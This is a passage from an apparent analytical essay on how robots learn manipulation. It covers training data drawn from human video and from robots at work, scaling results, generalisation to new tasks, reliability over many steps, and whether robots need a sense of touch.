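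Position matters just as much. If the pads give by a millimetre for every 20 newtons, a half-millimetre error in where the simulator puts the surface of the glass can turn a 10-newton squeeze into no squeeze. A walking robot can tolerate larger errors because it can usually recover with another step. Goldberg blames the sim-to-real gap in manipulation on contacts that keep changing, materials that deform slightly, and friction that depends on microscopic roughness. These are extremely difficult to measure, let alone model. Developers can vary the friction at random during training, but then the policy tends to learn a grip strong enough for the worst case, which can break fragile objects such as eggs.

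According to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the GAUGE benchmark compared three widely used physics engines with measured movements of real objects. None was accurate across all 14 families of tasks. The errors were largest for sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft bodies, which are involved in much housework. Developers therefore tend to use simulation to supplement real data. Nvidia, for example, trained an earlier model, GR00T 1.7, on about 8,000 simulated hours and 32,000 real ones.

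Video of people is by far the largest source. Goldberg puts YouTube at about 35,000 years of video. That looks much too low, since people upload about 30,000 years' worth every year, but he objects to the quality of the data. Ordinary video is flat, and training a robot requires an exact record of how the fingers and the object moved in three dimensions. He didn't expect computer vision researchers to be able to recover that motion from video in the foreseeable future.

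Companies have partly got round the problem by paying people to wear cameras on their heads. These record roughly what a camera on a robot's head would, and software or extra sensors can track the hands. Workers in Indian factories, kitchens and shops have recorded hundreds of thousands of hours this way, according to The Indian Express' *Why workers that are helping teach AI robots their trade are worried*. Reviewers then cut the footage into labelled actions such as "pick screw" and "align panel". *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) describes a company called Micro1, whose roughly 4,000 contractors send in more than 160,000 hours of footage of household chores a month. Its head of robotics data thinks robots will need "probably billions of hours". He has a commercial interest in a high estimate, but a billion hours is about 114,000 years,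 which is close to Goldberg's number.

The supply of data could still grow a lot. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) reports that workers at a Chinese garment factory get an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour for doing their usual jobs with a camera on. The retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours of data in two years with the help of up to 600,000 people. Figure pays the public to film chores through an app, which had received 37.5 million clips by October 2026. AI companies that have never built a robot may be buying data too. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that three frontier AI labs are customers of a start-up that pays gig workers to film themselves.

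Goldberg's 100,000 years comes to 876 million hours. At the garment workers' rate, filming that much would cost about $1.2 billion in bonuses. According to 易, data of this kind sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, so buying it would cost $12 billion to $36 billion. These sums should probably be doubled, because much of the footage is unusable. One data company told Yang that it could use only about half of what people sent in, and Ma and colleagues kept 50,000 hours out of 104,000. A few of the largest technology companies could still afford it, so if video of people counts as training data, closing the data gap need not take a century.

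It is harder to say whether human footage counts as robot training data. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, notes that the footage doesn't record touch or the torque at each joint, and doesn't reflect the limits of any particular robot's wrist or gripper. One compromise is to have people work with a hand-held gripper fitted with a camera, so that at least the fingers in the recording resemble the robot's. The electronics maker Xiaomi trained a model on more than 100,000 hours recorded this way.

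The remaining source of data is robots already at work. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels, about one every seven seconds of recording. The data include real objects and real mistakes, as the machines drop a parcel a few times an hour and a person has to help.

But Ambi's 22 years of data were already 22 times the size of the dataset Goldberg called the largest, and its machines are still nowhere near general-purpose, since they only sort and stack parcels. Factories run thousands of robots around the clock and save little of the data, partly because one weld looks like the next. Goldberg's example therefore undermines the assumption that every hour of data is equally useful. Closing the gap would also take about 18,000 years at Ambi's average of 5.5 years of data per year. His plan needs far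 more robots, and they have to keep taking on new kinds of work.

### How fast the datasets are growing

When *EgoDex* came out in 2025, its 829 hours of people using their hands, with every finger tracked, made it the largest dataset of its kind. In February 2026, *DreamDojo* introduced 44,000 hours of first-person video. By August, Dyna Robotics (2026) had trained a model on more than a million hours. The amount of data had doubled about ten times in roughly fifteen months. Growth like that can't last long, and much of it came from companies realising how cheap it is to put cameras on people who are already working.

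Another company, Generalist, has expanded its dataset more steadily. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours in November 2025, with more than 10,000 new hours a week. *GEN-1* reports over 500,000 in April 2026. The increase between the two implies roughly the same weekly rate, although the company had said collection was accelerating. The data for both models come from devices that people wear while they work.

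| Model or dataset | Reported | What it records | Hours | Years without a break | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoDex | 2025 | People, with tracked hands | 829 | 0.1 | *EgoDex* |
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | People wearing devices | 270,000 | 31 | Generalist |
| DreamDojo | February 2026 | First-person video | 44,000 | 5 | *DreamDojo* |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | People wearing devices | over 500,000 | 57 | Generalist |
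| DYNA-2 | August 2026 | First-person video | over 1,000,000 | 114 | Dyna Robotics |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | August 2026 | Hand-held grippers | over 100,000 | 11 | topicqueue |
| GR00T 2 | November 2026 | First-person video | 402,730 | 46 | Infobae |
| GR00T 2 | November 2026 | Teleoperated robots | 23,500 | 2.7 | Infobae |
| Human-1M | November 2026 | First-person video (100,000 hours public) | 1,000,000 | 114 | O’Shei |

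The hours aren't strictly comparable. *Motus2* (2026), for example, counts its recordings before filtering, so its model learned from fewer hours than the paper reports.

In little over a year, training data has gone through nearly seven of Goldberg's 16.6 doublings if recordings of people are included, but only about one and a half if, as in his count, only robot data is. The remaining gap depends almost entirely on how useful an hour of human video is for training robots, which several groups measured in 2026.

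### What another hour is worth

Researchers measure the value of data by prediction error and by task success. Prediction error is the difference between the movement a policy predicts and what the person or robot in a recording did next. It takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly. Task success is whether the robot gets the job done, which is what a customer cares about. A policy with low prediction error can still fail at the task, because a small error at the moment of contact can ruin an otherwise accurate movement.

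In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person human video, then trained each copy further on the same teleoperated demonstrations, usually 100 per task. They tested the copies on a robot with 22 degrees of freedom in each hand. The tasks were rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a deck, picking up fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 at 1,000 hours to 0.71 at 20,000. Prediction error on human video fell almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of the hours, and it tracked the robot's scores closely.

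Zheng and colleagues give the line as L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D), where L is the error and D is the number of hours. As printed, this can't be right, because the error would turn negative after about 3,000 hours, and an average of squares can't be negative. Perhaps D is in thousands of hours. The shape of the line matters more than the constants. Every doubling of the data reduces the error by the same amount, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000 but takes ten times as many extra hours. The returns per hour therefore diminish a lot, although Zheng and colleagues see no evidence of diminishing returns.

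Dyna Robotics tested the widest range. It trained its DYNA-2 model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of human video, and then on some robot data. The average scores on 14 tasks were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%, according to topicqueue, which cites the company's technical report. Dyna advertised a jump from 20% to between 80% and 90%, but that was on a single manufacturing task. Across all 14 tasks, each tenfold increase in data raised the score by an average of 11 percentage points. If that continued, Dyna's goal of 10 million hours would bring the score to 64%. Goldberg's full 100,000 years would bring it to about 85%, and a robot with that score would still fail too often for most customers to buy it.

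A straight-line forecast may be too pessimistic, though. The success rate for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% at a million. If many tasks behave like this, the average could rise quickly once enough of them reach their threshold, and nobody could predict that rise from the curve. The average could also stall if the remaining tasks depend on something video doesn't record.

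Ma and colleagues found the same kind of curve in simulation, where they could run far more trials. They trained models on between 100 and 50,000 hours of human video, gave each one 50 demonstrations of each of 50 two-armed tasks, and fitted the results to SR = a + b log₁₀(H), where SR is the success rate, H is the hours of video and b is the gain from a tenfold increase in video. The extra video mainly helped the robot cope with changed surroundings. With their stronger design, success stayed near 88% in familiar scenes but rose from 49% to 73% with new backgrounds. It rose from 21.5% to 43% when the clutter, lighting and table height changed as well. On real robots, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised success on 20 tasks the robots had not practised from 20% to 30.5%.

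Human video can also replace much of the robot data. In one of the tests by Ma and colleagues, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video and five robot demonstrations per task did better against new backgrounds than a model trained on fifty demonstrations and no human video. *HumanScale* (2026) compared equal hours of the two sources, up to 5,000, and the models trained on human video predicted a robot's movements better than those trained on robot data. The likely reason is that people wearing head cameras go to more places and handle more things than a robot in a data factory.

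Some results are less favourable. In *UniWAM* (2026), mixing human video into robot data made the robot worse at first, and only began to help at around 1,000 hours. Nvidia tested the value of its own video on 72 tasks. Using all of it instead of none raised the real robot's average score from 50% to 70%, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), but that gain took about 400,000 hours of video.

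Goldberg looks too pessimistic about human video. He was right that hand tracking is noisy, but the models learn from it anyway. Over 40,000 of the 50,000 hours that Ma and colleagues used were first-person internet videos in which software had estimated the hand positions.

Variety seems to matter at least as much as volume. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary, Hu and colleagues found that robots trained by imitation improved steadily as the number of different places and objects grew, whereas extra demonstrations of the same thing soon stopped helping. Ma and colleagues tested this with video, using two series of datasets. In the first, the number of tasks grew with the hours, from 62 tasks at 100 hours to 2,288 at 5,000. In the second, every dataset covered all 2,288 tasks. Success rose more steeply in the first series. Since both series end with the same 5,000-hour dataset, the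 first must have started lower, which means that 100 hours of video covering 2,288 tasks taught robots more than 100 hours covering 62.

Generalist drew the boldest conclusion from such curves, announcing in November 2025 that robotics is "no longer limited by data". It fits prediction error to a power law, L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, where D is the amount of data and D_c and α are constants for each task. Under this law, every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. In blind tests on real robots, models with more pretraining also succeeded more often. Five months later, the company reported that its new model averaged 99% success on selected tasks, including folding boxes and packing phones, with about an hour of robot data for each. Its previous model had averaged 64%, and a model with no pretraining 19%.

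This is probably the best evidence that data collected from people can lead to reliable work on a robot. But between the two models, the company only about doubled its dataset and also changed its training methods, so data alone can't explain the rise from 64% to 99%. Generalist also says that some of the tasks it tried don't reach 99%. It is still collecting data despite the cost, which suggests that data is still a limit.

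### Will data solve robotics?

Roboticists held a formal debate on that question in May 2025, at the close of a major conference in Atlanta, and published the arguments in *Science Robotics*. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the debate, which Goldberg moderated.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for training robots on data. Rus's best point was that robots can't be made to do many useful jobs any other way. Nobody can write equations for folding whatever comes out of a laundry basket, and the neat models engineers use in controlled settings fail outside them. Tedrake described a robot with simple grippers that learned to core and slice apples. Engineers used to program by hand what a robot should do when something slipped, but as his team's dataset grew, the robot began to recover from mistakes without such instructions.

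Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued for mathematical models. Kaelbling warned of systems that "work, until they suddenly don't", which is a serious problem for a machine that could hurt someone. Billard said that language and vision are poor precedents for robotics, because real robot data is scarce and physical tasks vary endlessly. Park argued that we already know a lot about motion and force from physics, so a robot shouldn't have to learn it all from examples. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech wanted to combine models with data, and had seen robots trained purely on raw data struggle with rare cases that a physical model could have predicted.

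Experiments since then have supported Rus and Tedrake more than Billard's warning about scarcity. Data proved much easier to get than it looked in 2025, and adding more still improves results. But the curves also strengthen Park's case, because if each improvement takes ten times as much data as the last, saving data becomes very valuable. Some of the savings come from ordinary engineering. Ma and colleagues, for example, used geometry to put hand movements from four sources into the same camera and wrist coordinates before training. With the same 1,000 hours of video, success rose from 43% to 52% against new backgrounds and from 18% to 26% in fully changed scenes. Going by the slopes of their curves, they would otherwise have needed roughly four to seven times as much video to get the same gains.

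Nvidia got a similar benefit from a separate planning model that splits a job into steps and checks each one. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* reports that GR00T 2 assembled toy vehicles in 97 or 98 out of 100 attempts with the planning model, compared with 71 to 84 without it. The robot had no extra recordings to learn from. Goldberg's calculation leaves out such savings, which may bring the date forward more than another million hours of video would. Tedrake, who argued for data in Atlanta, thinks the field will probably need both data and models, and that solving robotics may still take decades.

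## Whether robots can do tasks they were not trained on, and do them reliably

At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in 2025, the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres. A year later, a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran it in 9.39 seconds, then 8.86, then 8.64, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Usain Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra also ran 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 21.6 seconds. Its average speed over that distance was higher than Bolt's over 100 metres.

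Several of the robot sprinters, including the champion, failed to stop after the finish line and crashed into a padded barrier. Staff sprayed some of them with fire extinguishers, and nearly all of them left on stretchers. A person who can sprint can also slow down and can probably make a sandwich, but a robot with one of these abilities doesn't necessarily have the others. Rodney Brooks told Scientific American that seeing a robot do one thing well fools people into thinking it has a human's general competence.

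### Why running improved first

Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is relatively simple because "the floor doesn't do anything". For the same reason, a simulator for running mostly has to model the robot's own body, which its builders know in detail. A running track also has none of the kerbs that trip up Jim Fan's blind gymnast.

Engineers also made the recent gains without a new idea. After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, Alan Fern of Oregon State University, who helped build the two-legged robot Cassie, told Scientific American that the basic principles of robot walking had been around for a while, and that "good old-fashioned engineering and investment" had made the difference. Cassie set an earlier 100-metre record of 24.73 seconds in 2022, according to Boston 25 News' *2,000 humanoid robots take part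 in robot olympics*.

Picking up a can of Coke is hard to rehearse. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave it to Understanding AI as an example of a task that looks simple but is very difficult. A full can weighs about 350 grams and is stiff because of the gas inside, while an empty one looks the same but weighs about 15 grams and dents under a light squeeze. If a finger nudges the can before the hand closes, the can slides or tips over, and the robot has to adjust to its new position. Practice with cans is also of limited use for handling a bag of crisps or a pillow, which respond differently to touch.

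The Games also included practical events, and robots did worse at them. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that humanoids struggled to hammer nails. Robots that succeeded at practical tasks may have been controlled by a person. Running and dancing had to be autonomous, but the rules gave half credit for practical tasks completed by remote control, according to Gizmodo.

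### Holson's household tasks

The first Games disappointed Benjie Holson, who thinks people mostly want robots to do their chores. In September 2025, his *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* set out fifteen tasks for general-purpose robots. Holson filmed himself doing each task, and a robot had to do it by itself in no more than ten times as long as Holson took, shown in a single uncut video at normal speed. The table lists the first robot makers to complete each task, as of January 2026.

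| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door with a lever: nobody | Self-closing pull door with a lever: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang a dress shirt and do up a button: nobody |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
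| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange without tools: nobody |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own hand: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year to a year and a half. Physical Intelligence published its ten successes in December 2025. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* counts eleven, presumably because the company's robot also peeled an orange, but it broke the rules by using a metal tool. The robot could not do the dress shirt task because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. In the key task, Holson wanted someone to drop the keys into the robot's palm, but this robot picked them up from a table.

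None of these tasks was new to the robot when it was filmed, because the company had already fine-tuned its general model (trained it a little further) on teleoperated recordings of each one. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that most tasks needed less than nine hours of data. On average, the robot succeeded on 52% of attempts and completed 72% of each task. It took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of them.

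As a control, the company fine-tuned a vision-language model that had learned from images and text, but not from robots, on the same tasks. That model never completed a task, and on average it got 9% of the way. So practice on other robot tasks did carry over to these ones. A model with that practice still needed training on a new task, but only a little.

Holson thinks the robot might fail with a different sock, or on another table in different lighting. He told Scientific American that each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data. By that rule, a sock policy that needed eight hours of data for one set-up would need 80 to cope with one kind of variation and 800 to cope with two. Even so, the results led him to shorten his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six, which would mean about 2032 or later. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins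 humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him admitting that he had also expected several of the tasks to require force sensing or hands with many fingers, but the winning robots had only cameras and pincers.

In April 2026, a Chinese company reported that its robot had peeled an orange with its hands alone, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, which calls the company Star Motion Era, gives the time as 1 minute 47 seconds, about a minute faster than Physical Intelligence's robot, which used a tool. The company's robot also turned a sock inside out after 120 training examples, about a third fewer than the 176 that Physical Intelligence used. If training needs keep falling by that much every few months, fine-tuning will soon be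 much less of a burden, although one task is thin evidence for a trend.

Holson responded to the early results with fifteen harder tasks in January 2026. Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, asks robots to:

- catch a thrown egg, fry one sunny-side up and plate it, and separate a yolk from the white using the shell;
- clean up ketchup without leaving residue, hammer a nail flush with the wood, and throw a yo-yo;
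- make a bed, put on a fitted sheet, and put a cover on a duvet;
- open a granola bar, turn to page 67 of a paperback held in the hand, and sort a poker hand without showing it;
- carry a coffee table through a door with a person, take out the rubbish, and get into a car and buckle up.

Around the start of September, Understanding AI knew of no solution to any of them. The closest result was probably a May video in which two of Figure's humanoids tidy a bedroom in under two minutes and make the bed together. But Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* mentions only a comforter, and Holson also requires two sheets and decorative pillows.

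The first list was nearly finished in about three months, while the second had lasted more than seven with no known winner. One likely reason is that some of the second list's tasks require speed. A robot can take ten minutes to make a sandwich, but it has to move fast to catch an egg, swing a hammer or use a yo-yo. Holson also checks the results more strictly now, because some readers had complained that the robots waved a sponge about without cleaning much. Fewer companies may also have entered. The second list still seems the better guide to how wide a range of tasks robots could handle in 2026, since Holson wrote it after seeing what they could do.

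### What was new to the robot

Companies use the word "generalisation" whether a robot faces a new object, a new place, a new task or even a new body of its own.

Galbot had to train its robot in a Chinese pharmacy warehouse to pick up each new product the warehouse stocked, whereas a new employee wouldn't need separate training for each one. The robot takes boxes off a shelf one at a time and drops them into a chute for delivery workers. When Understanding AI's reporter saw it in May 2026, it needed about 40 seconds per item, although Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast.

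Physical Intelligence has made more progress with new places. Its π0.5 model, from April 2025, could do jobs lasting up to ten minutes in homes it had not been trained in, according to daily.dev's summary of a talk by two of the company's researchers. The robot had practised similar chores elsewhere. The company then used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own scored attempts, to make a later model, π\*0.6, faster and more reliable at particular tasks.

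*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can do several of those tasks, such as making espresso and folding laundry, about as well as the specialised versions but without extra training for each. The main change was to the labels on the training data. A network trained on good and bad attempts at folding a shirt, with no labels to tell them apart, tends to produce something in between. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and sometimes added a picture of what the scene should look like a moment later. When the robot is in use, its instructions specify a fast, high-quality attempt with no mistakes. The labels let the model learn from failures that developers would otherwise throw away.

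In the clearest test, Physical Intelligence ran the model on a pair of industrial arms that had never folded anything in the training data. The arms folded T-shirts successfully 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. That roughly matched experienced operators steering those arms through the task for the first time. The task itself wasn't new, because other robots in the data had folded plenty of laundry. Still, if skills transfer between robots this well, a company with a new robot doesn't have to start its data collection from scratch.

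It is less clear how new the task was when Ai and colleagues had a robot load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The robot succeeded 5% of the time on its own and 95% of the time when a person talked it through the steps, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). It could evidently make the movements but lacked the plan, which is encouraging for people who expect language models to supply the planning. The coached attempts can also be used to train a second model to give the instructions, so someone could teach a robot a chore by talking to it and then let it work alone.

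The Decoder doubts that the air fryer was very unfamiliar to the robot. Physical Intelligence had found only two recordings in its own data of a robot closing an air fryer, but it had also trained on a public collection in which a different robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. The company calls those recordings quite different from what its robot did. It also concedes that, with so much data, nobody can be certain which tasks are really new, but argues that this makes no practical difference.

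The air fryer robot may have succeeded because someone had already recorded something very similar, or because it combined skills in a way nobody had recorded. The result is consistent with both explanations, but the difference matters a lot for a forecast. If robots succeed because of very similar recordings, developers have to record nearly everything people do, including the odd jobs that come up once a year. If robots can combine skills in new ways, developers need far fewer recordings.

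The work of the company's partners is better evidence of how far generalisation had got by late 2026. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), published in October, describes a service that lets other companies use its latest models. These partners still collect demonstrations, fine-tune the model, test it, and use the failures to decide what to record next. The reported failures are mundane, such as an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop or a part that landed in the wrong position. One company, Almond, took only four days to get its two-armed robot to smooth the edges of small metal parts used to build the same robot. Four days per job is short enough for robots to spread gradually from one job to another, if the result is reliable enough to leave running.

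When Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5* in November 2026, it reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That rate is impressive for a working plant, but production lines handle much the same parts every day, so it is much better evidence of reliability than of generalisation.

### Fifty steps in a row

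Whether 96% is good depends on how many steps the robot has to get right. If the steps are independent, their success rates multiply, as with the jam jar. Cooking a simple meal might take 50 steps. At 99% per step, the robot finishes the meal 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and at 99.9% it finishes 95% of the time. To finish 99 meals out of 100, it can fail at only about one step in 5,000.

This arithmetic may make robots look further from useful than they are, because it assumes that any failed step ruins the job. People often fumble and try again. Suppose a robot succeeds at 99% of steps, notices every failure, and gets one more try at each. A step then fails only if both tries do, which happens once in 10,000 steps, and the robot finishes 99.5% of its meals even though its hands are no better. If it notices only four failures in five, it finishes about 90%.

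Noticing failures is very important, and robots are bad at it. Roberts writes in *Beyond Spectacle* that error recovery is the hardest part of a complex task, and that robots at the 2026 Games had trouble with things like a cable resting at the wrong angle or a package that shifted unexpectedly. Some errors, such as dropping an egg, also can't be fixed by trying again.

On long jobs, a robot also has to keep track of what it has already done. When Understanding AI looked into it, Physical Intelligence's most recent model could remember up to 15 minutes of its own work by condensing what it had seen into text. That is enough to fry an egg but not to rebuild an engine. The steps of a job also aren't really independent, since a badly placed pan makes every later step harder.

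### When a person has to step in

Customers care about how often a person has to help a robot that can't recover by itself. The number of interventions per hour is the number of steps the robot attempts in an hour multiplied by the share that fail without recovery. At 90 items an hour, the pace of Galbot's robot, a 96% success rate with no recovery would mean 3.6 interventions an hour. A 99.9% success rate would mean one about every 11 hours.

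A factory can tolerate a fairly high failure rate if the robot works separately from the production line. Staff are already nearby and will have seen most of the failures before. If each failure takes two minutes to fix, 3.6 an hour would take up about seven minutes of an attendant's time, so one attendant could look after eight robots at most. The failure rate must be much lower for a robot that feeds a moving production line, because every stop delays everyone further down the line.

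A home usually has no attendant to help a stuck robot, and the robot is of little use if its owner has to stay nearby to do so. Suppose a household robot attempts 500 steps a day and can't recover from failures. If it succeeded at 99.9% of steps, it would get stuck about every other day, and at 99.99%, about every three weeks. Many people would accept a failure every other day if it meant a sock left on the floor, but far fewer would if it meant a pan left on a lit stove. Second Thoughts points out that a self-driving car in trouble can brake as a last resort, whereas a household robot that freezes might topple over or trip the person it was helping.

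Speed matters less in homes than in factories, since few owners would mind if the laundry took all night. But the failures that matter most in homes are rare and varied, which makes them hard to train for, while a factory robot encounters the same few problems thousands of times. This is a good reason to expect robots in factories well before homes, even if the same model runs the robots in both.

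### What success rates in demonstrations leave out

A video can hide failed attempts and remote operators. When Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a party in October 2024, it seems fairly clear that people were controlling them. Second Thoughts notes that a video's scene may also have been arranged to avoid anything the robot isn't ready for. Holson required his first entrants to post video at normal speed, but dropped the rule for the second list, joking that getting robot companies to follow it was an impossible challenge.

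Long demonstrations are better evidence of reliability than short ones, but a company can still repeat a long demonstration until it succeeds and release only that take. Early in 2026, Figure released a film of a humanoid performing 61 actions in a row over four minutes. If each action succeeded 99% of the time, with no second chances, the robot would complete the sequence on 54% of attempts, so the company would need about two takes on average. At 95% per action, it would need about 23 takes, which is still feasible. The film therefore can't establish whether the robot fails at one action in 100 or one in 20.

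A published success rate is much more useful than a film, and Physical Intelligence deserves credit for publishing a rate of 52% with films in which its robots looked much more reliable. But the rate applies to the objects, lighting and tasks the company chose. It may count retries as successes or leave out the time taken, and a person may have coached the robot. Exame points out that robotics has no widely accepted benchmarks, so outsiders struggle to check what companies report.

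The number of attempts also matters, because a perfect score over 20 attempts doesn't rule out a rather unreliable robot. A robot that succeeds 86% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of completing 20 attempts without a failure. To be 95% confident that the true success rate is above 99%, a company needs about 300 attempts without a failure, and for 99.9% it needs about 3,000. A video showing that many attempts would be too long for most viewers. Jonathan Hurst, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told AP that the real measure of progress will be humanoids working autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories and generating economic value. At 90 items an hour, a robot doing such work would make 300 attempts in less than three and a half hours.

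## Whether robots need a human-like sense of touch

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, according to research that Brooks cites in his essay on dexterity. The four types of receptor differ in how large a patch of skin they respond to and in whether they keep firing under steady pressure or only when the pressure changes. Muscles and tendons have sensors too, so a person wearing thick gloves can still tell a full bottle from an empty one. Copying all of this would require roughly the following parts.

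| In the body | What it detects | Nearest robot part |
|---|---|---|
| Merkel cells | Gentle, steady indentation, which gives shape and texture | Dense grid of pressure sensors |
| Meissner corpuscles | Faint vibration as an object starts to slip | Fast slip sensor |
| Pacinian corpuscles | Rapid vibration, including vibration that travels through a tool | Microphone in the fingertip |
| Ruffini endings | Stretching of the skin | Sensor for sideways force, or shear |
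| Muscle spindles | Length and stretch of a muscle | Joint-angle sensor |
| Golgi tendon organs | Tension in a muscle | Force or torque sensor at the joint |

People also get a lot of information about what they touch by moving their hands. The University of Oxford's *The science of human touch* explains that people constantly press, slide and adjust, so even a perfect pressure map of a still hand would leave out much of that information.

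Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden to show how much fingertips matter. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb, though she can still feel the rest of her fingers and the forces in her muscles, and the task takes her four times as long. She fails several times to get a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn the match the right way round.

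The films are good evidence that touch makes people faster, but she did light the match, and she presumably had little practice at working with numb fingers. An older film suggests that a machine could manage with less sense of touch than a human hand has, at least when a person controls it. *Tactile Robotics* (Lepora, 2025) describes a 1950s newsreel in which a remote-controlled arm, of a kind developed for handling radioactive material, strikes a match and lights a secretary's cigarette. The arm had a pinch gripper and no skin. Metal tapes connected it to the controls, so the operator could feel forces but not textures or slips.

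### Brooks's argument against learning from video

Brooks argues that networks learned speech, images and language from signals people already knew how to record, using front ends engineers had built to prepare them. Nobody has an established way to record touch and play it back, and video of hands doesn't capture the information touch provides, so he thinks training on video won't make robots dexterous.

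Brooks developed part of this argument in reply to Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who wrote in 2019 that building human knowledge into AI tends to get in the way of methods that make better use of computing power. Brooks answered that people had still decided what to feed the networks. Telephone engineers, for example, could tell that a compressed signal still contained the words if a listener at the other end understood them. Nobody can run the same check for touch, because no device can faithfully reproduce one person's sense of touch for another.

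Brooks is right about the history, but it may only show that a well-designed front end reduces the amount of training data needed. Language models learn their tokens from raw text, with little human guidance. Since 2020, image networks called vision transformers have matched older designs despite having much less built-in structure, provided they are trained on enough pictures. This approach doesn't help much with touch, because there is far less touch data than image data.

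### Getting by without touch

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that video leaves out what touch provides. Physical Intelligence's robots spread peanut butter and turned a key without force sensors. Holson told Scientific American that he thinks the policy infers force from the images of a wrist camera close to the fingers, which show the rubber fingertips bending and the knife pressing into the bread.

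A camera can't detect very small forces this way. If the fingertips give by a millimetre for every 20 newtons, a camera that can make out a tenth of a millimetre can measure force to within about 2 newtons. That is probably precise enough for peanut butter. A strawberry weighs about 0.2 newtons, so picking one up without bruising it would take softer fingertips or a sharper camera.

People can do a lot by sight too. For more than twenty years, the da Vinci surgical robot gave surgeons almost no force feedback, so they judged the tension of their stitches by looking at the thread and tissue. Ian Waterman, a British man who lost his sense of touch and limb position below the neck at 19, taught himself to walk, dress and drive by watching his limbs.

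Robots can also estimate force from the current their motors draw. Torque is proportional to current, so the force at a fingertip is roughly F = kNI/r, where k is the motor's torque per amp, N is the gear ratio, I is the current and r is the distance from the joint to the fingertip. With k = 0.005 newton-metres per amp, N = 100 and r = 5 centimetres, each amp corresponds to 10 newtons. But if friction in the gears uses up a tenth of an amp, the robot can't distinguish a 1-newton touch from no touch. Current also gives only one number per joint, which doesn't show where on the finger the object is or whether it is slipping.

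In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) still argued that companies are collecting the wrong data and teaching robots the wrong thing. He was less sure of his further argument that learning may be the wrong approach altogether. He conceded that camera-only training might work for suction cups, since a soft cup adapts to the surface by itself. He responded to the successes mainly by pointing out that company videos mostly show slow pinch grasps. He wants to see a robot hand grasp objects that are out of sight, or handle several small objects at once.

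Some laboratory robot hands have a sense of touch. Queen Mary University of London's *Robotics team develops hand with unprecedented human-like touch* (2025) describes a hand with sensors spread across it that can pick up two objects at the same time.

The way companies collect data supports Brooks here. Teleoperators usually can't feel what the robot is touching, so nearly all the tasks they record can be done by sight. Camera-only policies are therefore good at folding towels, where the grip is visible and an error of a centimetre or two does no harm. The recordings contain few tasks that operators can't do without touch, such as finding a key in a pocket.

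### Policies with and without touch

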